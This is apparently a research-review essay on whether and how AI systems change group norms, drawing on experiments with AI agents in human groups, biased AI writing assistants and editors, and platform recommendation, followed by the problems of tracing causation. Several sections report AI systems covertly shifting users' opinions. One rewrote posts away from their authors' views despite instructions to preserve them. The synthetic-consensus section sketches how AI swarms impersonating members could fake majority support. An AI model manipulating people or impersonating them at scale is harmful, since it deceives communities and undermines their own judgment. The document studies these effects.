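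Other people's reactions could make the effect larger or smaller. Since people adjust their punishment to what they see others do, leniency among AI users could make others more lenient too, although Fabbri and Carbonara's results suggest that severity spreads more easily. But the 900 members who don't use the assistant might correct the 100 who do, which would protect the old norm from the AI's influence. For example, if a user has become curt after months of giving commands to a chatbot, others may soon tell them that "we don't talk to people like that here".

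## Can AI change what a group treats as normal?

A person who becomes curt or lenient after dealing with AI changes a norm only if other people come to expect the same behaviour. Researchers have therefore begun to study whole groups, either by adding AI agents as members or by examining AI tools that edit and sort what members tell each other. This work includes experiments on people, computer simulations, and arguments about what could happen.

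### Describing a shape with AI partners

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, ran an experiment that resembles the naming game but lets players write whatever they like. Each group had 24 members, a mix of people and copies of a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, each member met a random partner, and both wrote an English sentence describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were, if any.

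To measure agreement, the researchers used software to represent the meaning of everyone's last-round sentences as lists of numbers, then compared them. A score near 1 means almost everybody wrote much the same thing.

| Share of AI agents | People and agents | Agreement in the last round | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
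| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents ended up with similar scores but very different descriptions. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. On a scale from 0 for pure geometry to 1 for a vivid comparison with something real, the final sentences averaged 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18. Almost no sentence in the 18-agent group described the figure as doing something. The six people in that group wrote a quarter of its sentences, so they had evidently stopped describing the figure that way too.

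Chen and colleagues also compared how far people and agents moved towards each other's opening descriptions. In all three groups where at least a third of members were agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. The researchers say this is because copies of one model write similar sentences before any interaction, and change them less than people do from round to round. Someone who meets several agents therefore keeps reading much the same description. When agents made up a third or half of the group, this was enough to disrupt agreement among the people but not to replace it.

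The study had 127 participants in eight groups, one per condition, so the rise, fall and recovery in the table come from five groups. An all-human group that happened to hit on "rabbit" early might have scored higher than the one in the study. The paper reports very small p-values, but they can reflect only differences among group members, who had spent 40 rounds copying each other. They don't measure how much groups would differ under the same conditions.

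The recovery at 75% is also partly due to the number of agents. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs, and when 18 members are agents, 153 of those pairs are two agents and only 15 are two people. Agreement would have been fairly high even if the people had ignored the agents. The evidence that people moved towards the agents is more convincing, because the same pattern appeared in three separate groups.

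### Influence on wording and influence on concepts

People can pick up an AI's vocabulary without picking up its ideas. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues first listed the words that were still in use in each of the last five rounds. For each word, they counted how often agents and people had used it in the three rounds beginning with its first appearance, and divided each count by that side's share of the group:

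- agents' rate = agents' uses ÷ agents' share of the group
- people's rate = people's uses ÷ people's share of the group
- wording score = agents' rate ÷ (agents' rate + people's rate)

A score of 0.5 means that agents and people contributed in proportion to their numbers. When a third of the group were agents, the average score was 0.607. The paper describes this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but the formula adjusts for group size, so their raw share was smaller. If agents in such a group made 11 of the first 25 uses of a word, their rate would be 11 ÷ ⅓ = 33, the people's rate would be 14 ÷ ⅔ = 21, and the score would be 33 ÷ 54, or 0.61. The agents would have made 44% of the early uses, still well above their third of the group.

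To score concepts, the researchers used software to break each sentence into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and then grouped similar sentences. "A seated bunny" and "a rabbit sitting down" would probably count as the same concept. They calculated the concept score in the same way as the wording score, then divided it by the wording score. A ratio below 1 means agents influenced the wording more than the concepts.

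When agents made up a third of the group, the ratio was 0.60, which implies a concept score of about 0.36. The agents supplied more than their share of the words but less than their share of the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 when half the members were agents and 1.27 when three-quarters were. In that last group, the concept score reached its maximum of 1, so every lasting concept had started among the agents alone. Counting an AI's favourite words could therefore overstate its influence on ideas in some groups and understate it in others.

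The researchers ran three more groups, each with eight agents, to test what makes agents influential. Agents instructed to imitate their partners had less influence on concepts (a ratio of 0.34) and did not significantly change agreement. Agents instructed to stick to their own wording had more influence on concepts (1.30), but agreement fell by a further 9.6%. With a smaller, weaker model, agreement was 0.725, about as high as in the group with 18 agents, and the ratio fell to 0.46. The researchers think this model was too inconsistent to steer people in one direction. More capable models might steer people more strongly, but this is only a guess because each condition had a single group.

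### Did people resist the agents and then give in?

According to the paper's abstract, people "initially resist" expressions from partners they believe are AI and "gradually yield" to pressure to conform. The evidence for this is a questionnaire that participants answered after the 40-round game, although the wording suggests a change during the game. Each participant reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence.

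In groups where up to half the members were agents, participants were less willing to adopt a sentence they thought an AI had written. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. This is a difference between groups with few and many agents, and only six people were in the group with 18. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did.

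Across all groups, believing that the partner was an AI lowered willingness by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. Willingness was higher when the partner's sentence was close to what the whole group was writing. People may therefore take up a phrase because everyone seems to be using it, even if they would rather not accept it from a machine, much as Bicchieri would predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that this pressure grows with the number of agents, but the increase they measured was not statistically significant.

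As in the naming game, the players were settling on a convention, and nobody could tell a partner that calling the figure a rabbit was wrong.

### One bot in a group of four

A second experiment found that AI had hardly any effect on group behaviour. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) analysed 236 people who played in groups of three with a fourth player controlled by a simple program. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Half the groups believed the fourth player was a person, and half believed it was an AI. The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

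Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5. The label also had no detectable effect on how people played a prisoner's dilemma afterwards, or on which contributions they considered socially appropriate. People with a supposed AI in their group reported aligning slightly less with what the others expected of them, but this was one of several survey questions and could easily be a chance result.

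The program's strategy mattered surprisingly little too. The main statistical analysis may understate its effect because it controls for the group's previous contributions, which presumably include the program's own. But the raw averages also overlapped, and groups whose program gave nothing did no worse than those whose program matched the average.

One explanation is that players saw only the group's total. Suppose three people each give 40 tokens and the AI gives 100. Each person can work out from the total of 220 that the other three players gave 180, but those three could have given 60 each. If the AI gives nothing, the other three players' 80 tokens could have come from three players who gave about 27 each. Nobody can single out the AI as generous or selfish, so they have little reason to treat it differently.

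Players also had no way to punish anyone. Mutzner and colleagues say they studied whether people follow a norm, not whether they enforce it. They cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less than people with human partners. Only rewards and punishments together closed the gap. If players could see that the AI had given nothing and could fine it, its label might begin to affect how they act.

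The experiment cannot show how a group with a program differs from one without, because every group had one. It also doesn't contradict the tangram study, because a single hidden contributor lacks the advantages agents had there: each agent's sentence was visible, copying it was rewarded, and up to 18 agents pushed in the same direction.

### Picking up an AI's vocabulary

The tangram players used the agents' words while agents were still in the group. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested whether people keep using an AI's words with other people after the AI is gone. They use "spillover" to mean an effect that carries over from talking with an AI to talking with people.

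In their first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had secretly instructed it to write either warmly or formally. The warm version often used words like "sorry", and the formal one used words like "regarding". Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which version each participant had used spent about five minutes asking them about the task, including what approach a customer service team should agree on.

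People would repeat some of the assistant's words because they were talking about the same complaints, so the researchers compared each person's speech with the words that person had seen and the words users of the other version had seen. The average utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own version and 2.79 from the other. The difference, about one extra word every five utterances, is too small for a listener to notice but unlikely to be due to chance. It remained when the researchers removed utterances that mentioned the AI.

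In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed times. It was either helpful or unhelpful, and sounded either human or robotic. After it used a term for a main element of the puzzle, teams' use of that term rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Teams with an unhelpful robotic assistant did not adopt its terms for main elements. But unhelpful assistants raised use of their terms for minor items by about 11 points, even though most participants did not trust the assistant or think of it as a team member. Each type of assistant was tested with only five teams, so these comparisons are rough.

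All the team members heard the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant's words spread to people who hadn't heard it. The interviewers in the first experiment hadn't heard it, but the researchers did not check whether they picked up any words from the participants. No one in either experiment treated the assistant's terms as the right ones or corrected a person for using others. Riedl and colleagues measured how people talked and worked together, not whether they enforced norms.

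### When AI edits what people post

AI can also influence a group by rewriting the messages its members send each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a tool for improving their posts, which it has since discontinued. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on similar tasks, using human-written texts about 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

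The models shifted the texts anyway, and mostly in the same directions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), their edits favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and disfavoured atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted these shifts. For example, the models expressed positive views of atheism but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. One model, Gemma, made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may reflect a tendency towards upbeat wording rather than a political position.

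These tests involved no readers. To estimate what such edits might do to a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people update their opinions repeatedly:

- new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts after AI editing

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the editor moves every post a fixed fraction of the way towards its own position. The researchers compare this to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

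Suppose forum members' support for compulsory sourcing averages 0.4, and an editor shifts the opinion in every post 20% of the way towards 0.8. Editing everybody's posts once would raise the average expressed opinion by 0.08, to 0.48. Members then read the edited posts, change their minds a little and write new posts, which the editor shifts again. Average support eventually settles at about 0.53, a rise of 0.13, if members' stubbornness is 0.3, and at about 0.66 if it is 0.1.

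The researchers then simulated the process on a real map of follower links among about 80,000 Twitter users, using Gemma's measured edits instead of the simple formula. When 60% of simulated users had their posts edited, average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the edits by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of editing. The total change could still be small, since the effect of a single round can be tiny if it pushes some posts up and others down.

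The simulation does not separate the tool's direct influence on people who read edited posts from its indirect influence on people whom those readers later persuade without it. It also assumes that users accept every edit and that readers take the edited post as the writer's real opinion. People might discount what they read if they noticed that half their friends had started to sound alike. As in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, nobody in the simulation rebukes anyone, and opinions spread rather than beliefs about what the group expects.

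A platform's own instructions can also introduce a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the AI system Grok explains other people's posts, and tried it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok supported the post's position in only 35% of its statements about posts in favour of abortion rights, but in most of its statements about posts against them. The researchers then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time, and the bias was no longer statistically significant without the one that called for "challenging mainstream narratives". They didn't measure whether Grok's explanations changed readers' minds.

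### Autocomplete and private attitudes

Experimental evidence suggests that writing with a biased AI changes the writer's mind. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side affected both what participants wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

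*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote unaided. This shift was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list, and it also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest public description of the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

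The second experiment measured attitudes weeks in advance and covered four other topics, including fracking and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Telling participants about the bias beforehand or immediately afterwards made no difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced by them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

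These large randomized experiments are strong evidence that an assistant can change its users' opinions in the short term. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test how long the change lasts. They also measured participants' own opinions about testing or fracking, not their beliefs about what other people thought. For the forum, a similar result would mean that 100 users had come to like sourcing more, without necessarily believing that the forum expects it or that they should tell others so.

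### Labels, likes and what others seem to approve of

Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, did measure beliefs about other people. They showed 1,021 participants a social media post about digital immortality, which means using chatbots or avatars to interact with the dead. The post was labeled as recommended by a social contact, recommended by an algorithm, or popular ("most read"), and a control group saw no such label. They chose an unfamiliar topic because people without firm views might rely more on these labels.

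The labels did not affect how common or accepted participants thought it was to discuss the issue or act on it, even among those who thought highly of algorithms. Participants were more inclined to engage with the issue if they believed that others did, especially people close to them. This is a correlation, however, and may arise because people who care about a topic assume that their friends do too.

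A label on one post is a weak treatment compared with months of using a feed, so the result doesn't rule out that recommendation systems affect norms. But it does suggest that people don't infer a norm from every algorithmic cue. They may need to see other people behave in a certain way or be rewarded for it.

Social rewards seem to affect how often people express moral outrage. In 2021, William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found that users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. In experiments on a simulated platform, participants also learned to favour outraged posts when those earned more likes. This is the platform research closest to norm enforcement, because people often direct outrage at someone who has broken a norm. The likes came from other users and no chatbot was involved,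 but platforms decide which posts people see and can therefore affect which rebukes get likes. If the forum's ranking system promoted sharp replies about missing sources, members might learn to write more of them, even if the system had no rule about sources.

### Synthetic consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that somebody could deliberately deceive a group about how many people support a norm, which the earlier examples did not require. They describe swarms of AI agents that keep separate identities, remember past conversations, coordinate towards a goal and vary their wording to look independent. Such a swarm could produce what they call synthetic consensus, a false impression that many unrelated people agree. Some people would adopt the view because it seemed popular, and would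 add to the impression by repeating it.

In the threshold model, suppose 350 of the forum's 1,000 members cite their sources, and the rest would join them if they thought 60% did. Adding 625 fake accounts that always cite sources, each posting as often as a real member, would make the share look like 60%. If members judge by the posts they see, 125 accounts that post five times as often would be enough. One operator using AI agents could run that many accounts far more cheaply than a team of people could. Once enough real members had switched, the operator could withdraw the agents and leave the members to enforce the rule on each other.

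Schroeder and colleagues expect the risk of these harms to be greatest where platforms reward coordinated messages and make little effort to check who is behind them, and they note that growing scepticism or a move to smaller communities could reduce it. They also acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human workers, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back, which is plausible but still a forecast.

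Chen and colleagues take their tangram results as evidence of when this could work. Their agents had no common plan and were trying to match their partners, yet they drew people towards their own descriptions, so a swarm might not need to be very persuasive. But the comparison holds only in part, because the tangram players earned money by agreeing, while members of a real community can argue, leave or question who the newcomers are.

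The same tools could serve goals that most people would welcome. Chen and colleagues suggest using a small number of agents to help a group reach agreement while leaving the content to its human members. But Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because honest operators would have to give up impersonation and emotional manipulation, which account for much of a swarm's effectiveness. A forum that openly used an agent to thank members for citing sources would differ from one that invented 125 enthusiastic members, even if both ended up with the same norm.

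## Why is the AI's part so hard to trace once people enforce the norm?

In the tangram experiment, the researchers knew which players were AI agents and had a copy of every sentence, so they could work out where a word had come from. Someone investigating the forum would have only the assistant's logs, which cover 100 members, and what 1,000 people posted in public and what they remember.

### The logs cover only the first step

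Suppose the assistant leads 20 of its users to start rebuking people for unsourced posts, and each person who rebukes others brings in 0.8 new rebukers on average. The first 20 bring in 16, those 16 bring in about 13, and the numbers keep shrinking:

- total = 20 + 16 + 12.8 + 10.2 + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 100

None of the 100 people would have started without the assistant, but its logs can account for only 20 of them. If the other 80 don't use it, they are on average five corrections away from anyone it influenced directly.

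An investigator who counts 100 rebukers can't work out how many the assistant prompted directly without knowing how many more each rebuker prompts on average. If the average is 0.5, the assistant must have prompted 50 of them, but if it is 0.9, the assistant prompted only 10.

Once each rebuker brings in one or more others, the sum no longer has a finite total, and only the size of the group limits the spread. Suppose a rebuker would win over 1.5 others at the start, but later wastes some rebukes on members who already enforce the rule. The standard formula for the final size of an epidemic gives about 590 enforcers if the assistant sets off 5 members, and about 620 if it sets off 40. An initial push eight times as large changes the outcome by only about 6%. The final number of enforcers is therefore very weak evidence of how hard the AI pushed. A norm can also outlast its source, so the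 assistant may no longer be present when someone counts the enforcers.

### Members shape the group that shapes them

Investigators often can't use members' posts to estimate how strongly the members influence each other. The economist Charles Manski explains why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a working paper that he published as an article in 1993, and calls the difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, even after watching for a long time, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

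Suppose everyone on one of the forum's boards uses the assistant, and the share of posts with sources there rises by 50 percentage points. The assistant may have moved each member by 50 points directly, with no influence among members. Or it may have moved each member by 10 points directly, while each member also shifted by 0.8 points for every point that the board's average rose. Manski's equations contain the same multiplier as the sum above, so the second case also gives a rise of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. The posts would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which one happened.

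A board where only half the members use the assistant would be more informative. The non-users would not change in the first case, but in the second they would cite sources 20 points more often than before. This comparison works only if users and non-users would otherwise have behaved alike, and if the investigator knows whose behaviour each member pays attention to. A member might take her cue from the whole board, from three regulars she admires, or from another website. Manski shows that researchers who don't know which group people look to cannot work it out from behaviour alone.

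The dates on posts help somewhat. If members of one board start rebuking in March and their readers on another board start in April, influence in the opposite direction is unlikely. But Manski warns that timing can be conclusive only if researchers know how long influence takes. Some of the studies he reviewed assumed that people respond to their contemporaries, some assumed a delay of a few years, and others assumed that influence passes between generations, typically without giving evidence. A forum member might likewise read rebukes for months before writing one.

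### Similar people find each other

Friends often behave alike because they were alike before they met. This tendency, called homophily, can look just like influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, or because they became friends through a shared love of roller coasters and the same taste for thrills makes both of them want to jump. Stopping Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example influences him.

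Shalizi and Thomas prove that without strong assumptions, researchers cannot separate the two explanations by observation when an unmeasured trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave. On the forum, the trait might be conscientiousness. Conscientious members may seek each other out, try a writing assistant early, and lose patience with unsourced posts, all without influencing each other.

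Some researchers thought one-sided friendships could be used to detect influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should make Joey's behaviour predict Ian's more strongly than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 400 simulated people who did not influence each other and whose behaviour depended only on a hidden trait of their own. People were more likely to know others with a similar trait, and each named one friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the trait's range. The asymmetry still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

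They also demonstrate the opposite mistake, in which influence among friends makes a personal trait look like a cause. In a second simulation, people belonged to one of two types and mostly knew others of their own type. Each began with a choice made by coin toss, then kept copying randomly picked acquaintances. One type came to favour one choice, even though the types had no effect on the choices, and in one run this association reversed and later reversed back. If the forum's assistant users mostly talk to each other, a habit of citing sources could spread among them by chance in the same way, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the assistant had taught it to them.

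*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) measured how large such errors can be. In an experiment, Facebook hid some stories about friends' shared links from randomly chosen users, which showed how much seeing a friend share a link made people share it too. Eckles and Bakshy then estimated the same effect without the random assignment, as an outside researcher would have to. A simple comparison overstated it by 320%, so a true effect of 10 would have looked like 42. Adjusting for age, sex and similar facts barely helped. Adjusting for how often people had previously shared links from the same kind of source removed 91% of the error, and adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours raised this to over 97%.

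This is encouraging for an investigator with years of forum posts, which show who tended to cite sources before the assistant arrived. But Eckles and Bakshy caution that their success may not extend to rare or new behaviours. If hardly anyone on the forum used to rebuke people for missing sources, the old posts contain little information about who was inclined to do so.

### Some events move everyone at once

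Ian and Joey might also both jump because they are standing on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats such shared circumstances as a separate problem from similarity between friends, because people who know each other also tend to live through the same things. Likewise, the forum's members might behave alike because they all read about the same embarrassing hoax.

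*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) tested whether common methods would find social influence where there could hardly be any. It used surveys of 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend. Having a friend with acne appeared to raise the odds of acne by 62%, and having a friend with headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Teenagers also seemed to grow taller if their friends were tall. The acne and headache estimates were imprecise enough to be compatible with no effect, so height is the clearest example. All three results shrank and lost statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the environment that friends shared.

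*Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* describes the objections to earlier research on the spread of obesity, including their critique, as "none convincing to the entire community". The method's failure on height shows that a correlation between friends is not enough to establish influence, but it does not prove that the method failed on obesity, because nobody knows the true process behind real survey data.

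AI complicates this further because it is also one of the events that influence everyone. Forum members may start demanding sources because they worry that other people's posts contain claims made up by chatbots. AI would then have helped cause the norm, but the writing assistant's hint would not have, so removing the hint from the assistant would have made no difference.

### Source or echo?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up a norm that is already spreading. Suppose the share of forum posts that cite a source was 20% two years before an assistant's release, 25% one year before, 30% in the year of release, and 40% a year later. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the assistant's effect at 10 percentage points. But if the earlier trend had continued, the share would have reached 35% without the assistant, so its effect would be only 5 points. Even that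 may be an overestimate, because norms often spread faster as they become more common.

Research on vocabulary shows how hard it is to trace the AI's part in real data. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22 million words from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They chose unscripted conversation because nobody can now be sure that a written text is a person's own work. They searched for 34 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "surpass", and 117 synonyms for comparison. Only 20 of the overused words and 87 of the synonyms occurred in the podcasts.

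The overused words became about 23% more frequent on average, while the synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance. The results varied by word. "Surpass" more than doubled, but the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm", another word that chatbots supposedly overuse, became less common. "Align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

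Anderson and colleagues suggest that speakers may have picked up the words from AI, or that the words may have been coming into fashion anyway, since many were already spreading before ChatGPT. In the second case, the models would have learned a trend and perhaps sped it up. The word list makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because earlier research had chosen the words partly for having become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. A word that was becoming fashionable for some other reason would have been more likely to be included. The researchers conclude that "there is no counterfactual", meaning that nobody can observe how people would have talked without language models.

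Later evidence strengthens the link with AI but does not settle the cause. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while matched comparison words did not. A fashion among English speakers would not easily explain a pattern across so many languages. But journalists can use AI to write, so the increase may have come straight from chatbot text, with no change in how anyone speaks or thinks.

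The influence can also be circular. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that human data trains AI, which changes how people behave and therefore the data that trains future AI. The forum's most careful members may have written some of the text that trained the assistant to disfavor unsourced posts. Its users then write more posts with links, and the next version learns from those. By the third version, there may be no useful answer to whether the norm came from the forum or the AI. An investigator could still ask how much each version sped up the norm's spread.

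People can also turn against what they see as a machine's habit. Anderson and colleagues note that the use of "delve" in medical abstracts fell from about 22 to about 15 per million words between 2024 and early 2025, and suggest that writers may have come to associate it with AI. Similarly, if members of a forum came to see citing sources as a chatbot's mannerism, they might cite fewer of them. The assistant would then have shifted the norm in the opposite direction to its advice.

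### Nobody left to compare with

Researchers usually estimate an effect by comparing people who received something with people who did not. Enforcement biases this comparison because it spreads the influence to the second group. Suppose that before the assistant arrived, users and non-users both cited sources in 30% of their posts. Afterwards, users cite sources in 60% of their posts and non-users in 50%. If the assistant started the whole change, it raised the figures by 30 and 20 points, but the two groups differ by only 10. This difference shrinks as users enforce the norm more successfully on non-users, and if non-users caught up completely, the comparison would show no effect.

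*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* makes a related argument about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Since people would be influenced by other people's companions as well as their own, the paper predicts that some effects will be harder to detect because they will become visible only over long periods and across large populations. A person who avoids chatbots may therefore still be exposed.

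The paper cites an estimate by Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. If friendships formed at random, only about 1 in 1,500 teenagers with ten friends would have no friend who uses them that often. The real proportion is surely higher, because teenagers who avoid chatbots probably befriend each other. But these teenagers are likely to be unusual in other ways, and their friends may have other friends who use AI companions.

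Comparing users of different AI systems cannot reveal an influence that the systems share. The nine models that edited human-written posts mostly shifted them in the same directions, so comparing two such models would show only how their effects differ. Comparing the present with the years before chatbots avoids this difficulty, but much else has changed since then. Randomised experiments can create the missing comparison group in advance by keeping whole communities apart, but they cannot restore one that has already disappeared.

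### Why not just ask people?

Manski lists three kinds of evidence about social influence: experiments, observed behaviour and people's own statements. He thinks researchers need experiments and statements because behaviour alone reveals so little. Forum members could tell an investigator what they believe others expect of them, but they are much less likely to know whether the rule came from an AI.

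A member who learned the rule from a rebuke will probably name the rebuke's author as her source. Her answer would be true, but it takes the investigator back only one step. Suppose he then questions each person named in turn, and each member remembers the right person 70% of the time. In the example with 100 rebukers, he would correctly trace only about 25 of the 80 non-users to somebody the assistant had influenced directly.

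Those first 20 might not mention the assistant either. Most people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions denied that the suggestions had influenced them, although their attitudes had shifted. A user might instead say that sources keep out hoaxes. This may well be why she supports the rule today, but she could have thought of it after she began following the rule. Reasons for keeping a norm can be sincere and sensible without explaining how it began.

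### What would it mean for AI to have caused the norm?

Even with complete records, an investigator might not know what share of the norm to credit to the assistant. Suppose the assistant leads 20 members to start rebuking others in the same month that a moderator's new guidelines lead another 15 to start. If each rebuker brings in 0.8 others on average, the total is 175, of which 100 trace back to the assistant and 75 to the moderator. In this example the shares add up, so it makes sense to say that the assistant caused 57% of the enforcement.

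Credit can't be divided this neatly when the norm has a tipping point. Suppose the norm takes over only if at least 30 members start rebuking. The assistant's 20 and the moderator's 15 are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The norm would have failed without either one, so each could be given all of the credit. Now suppose it takes only 12. The norm would have taken over without the assistant, and also without the moderator. By this test neither made any difference, although together they clearly produced the norm. In such cases, "the AI's share" has no single correct value, and an investigator can only describe what would have happened under particular alternatives.

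The AI's measured effect therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines harm by comparison with two imagined worlds, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. On the forum, these comparisons can give different answers. If this company had never released its assistant, members might have used a competitor's with the same hint about sources, and the norm would have spread just as far. If every assistant had left out the hint, the norm might not have spread at all. Sometimes it is most accurate to describe the effect as a change in timing. If the forum would have adopted the norm anyway, but did so two years earlier because of the assistant, the assistant's effect was to add those two years.

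Each member also decided for herself whether to rebuke anyone, but the assistant's influence spread partly through those decisions. A member may have had good reasons for every rebuke she wrote, yet she might never have written one if an assistant user had not corrected her first.

### Contribution and blame

Free choice matters more when people ask who is to blame, but blame also depends on what each person knew, what they could have foreseen or prevented, and whether the norm did any harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes how American courts have handled similar disputes over video games, fast food and social media. Companies have often succeeded by arguing that a plaintiff's existing tendencies were responsible, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the risk was too obvious to need a warning. More recently, several courts have treated claims over missing warnings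 as potentially viable where companies knew of a danger and did nothing. Someone whom strangers drove off the forum would probably have a harder case than these plaintiffs, because she never used the assistant and several other people's decisions lie between her and its developer.

Yasseri and colleagues argue that designers, organisations, regulators and users share responsibility for reducing bias in systems of people and machines. Shared responsibility need not be divided in proportion to causal contribution. A developer whose harmless-looking hint unexpectedly transformed a forum may have contributed a great deal but deserve little blame. A developer who secretly tried to manipulate a community and failed may deserve more. A member who hounds newcomers over missing links is responsible for her cruelty whether she learned the rule from an assistant, a moderator or a friend.

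## Which experiments could measure the indirect influence?

If researchers randomly choose which communities get an AI system, conscientious members, embarrassing hoaxes and rising trends should be about equally common in communities with and without it. A randomised experiment can therefore avoid many of the problems that make old records hard to interpret. But what the researchers randomise matters a good deal, because the method software companies commonly use would miss much of the influence that spreads through enforcement.

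### Testing a feature inside one forum

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give a new feature to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* explains that these tests are much harder when people affect each other.

Suppose the company gives the writing assistant to a random half of a forum's members. Some months later, 12% of the members with access have rebuked someone for an unsourced post, compared with 9% of those without. This difference of 3 percentage points may understate the assistant's effect, because members without access have been reading rebukes from members with it, and some may have started rebuking people as a result. The test can't show how many members without access would have rebuked someone if the assistant had never reached the forum.

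Researchers sometimes deal with indirect influence by excluding anyone it may have reached. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics who appear to write with AI to academics who don't, and checks whether links between the two groups distort the result. The estimated gain in AI users' productivity in 2025 was 81% when the comparison group excluded academics with earlier links to AI users, and 88% when it excluded those with links at any time. The gain evidently does not come from such links, but this method removes the people whose behaviour would reveal an indirect effect.

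*Directional AI Advice* (2026) looked for an indirect effect by testing whether seeing patients who had access to a chatbot changed how physicians treated patients without access. The experiment found no such effect, and any change in the physicians' practice disappeared once it ended. This is weak evidence about norms that people enforce on each other, because a patient who consults a chatbot has little reason to tell her doctor how to treat other patients.

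### Randomising forums, then members

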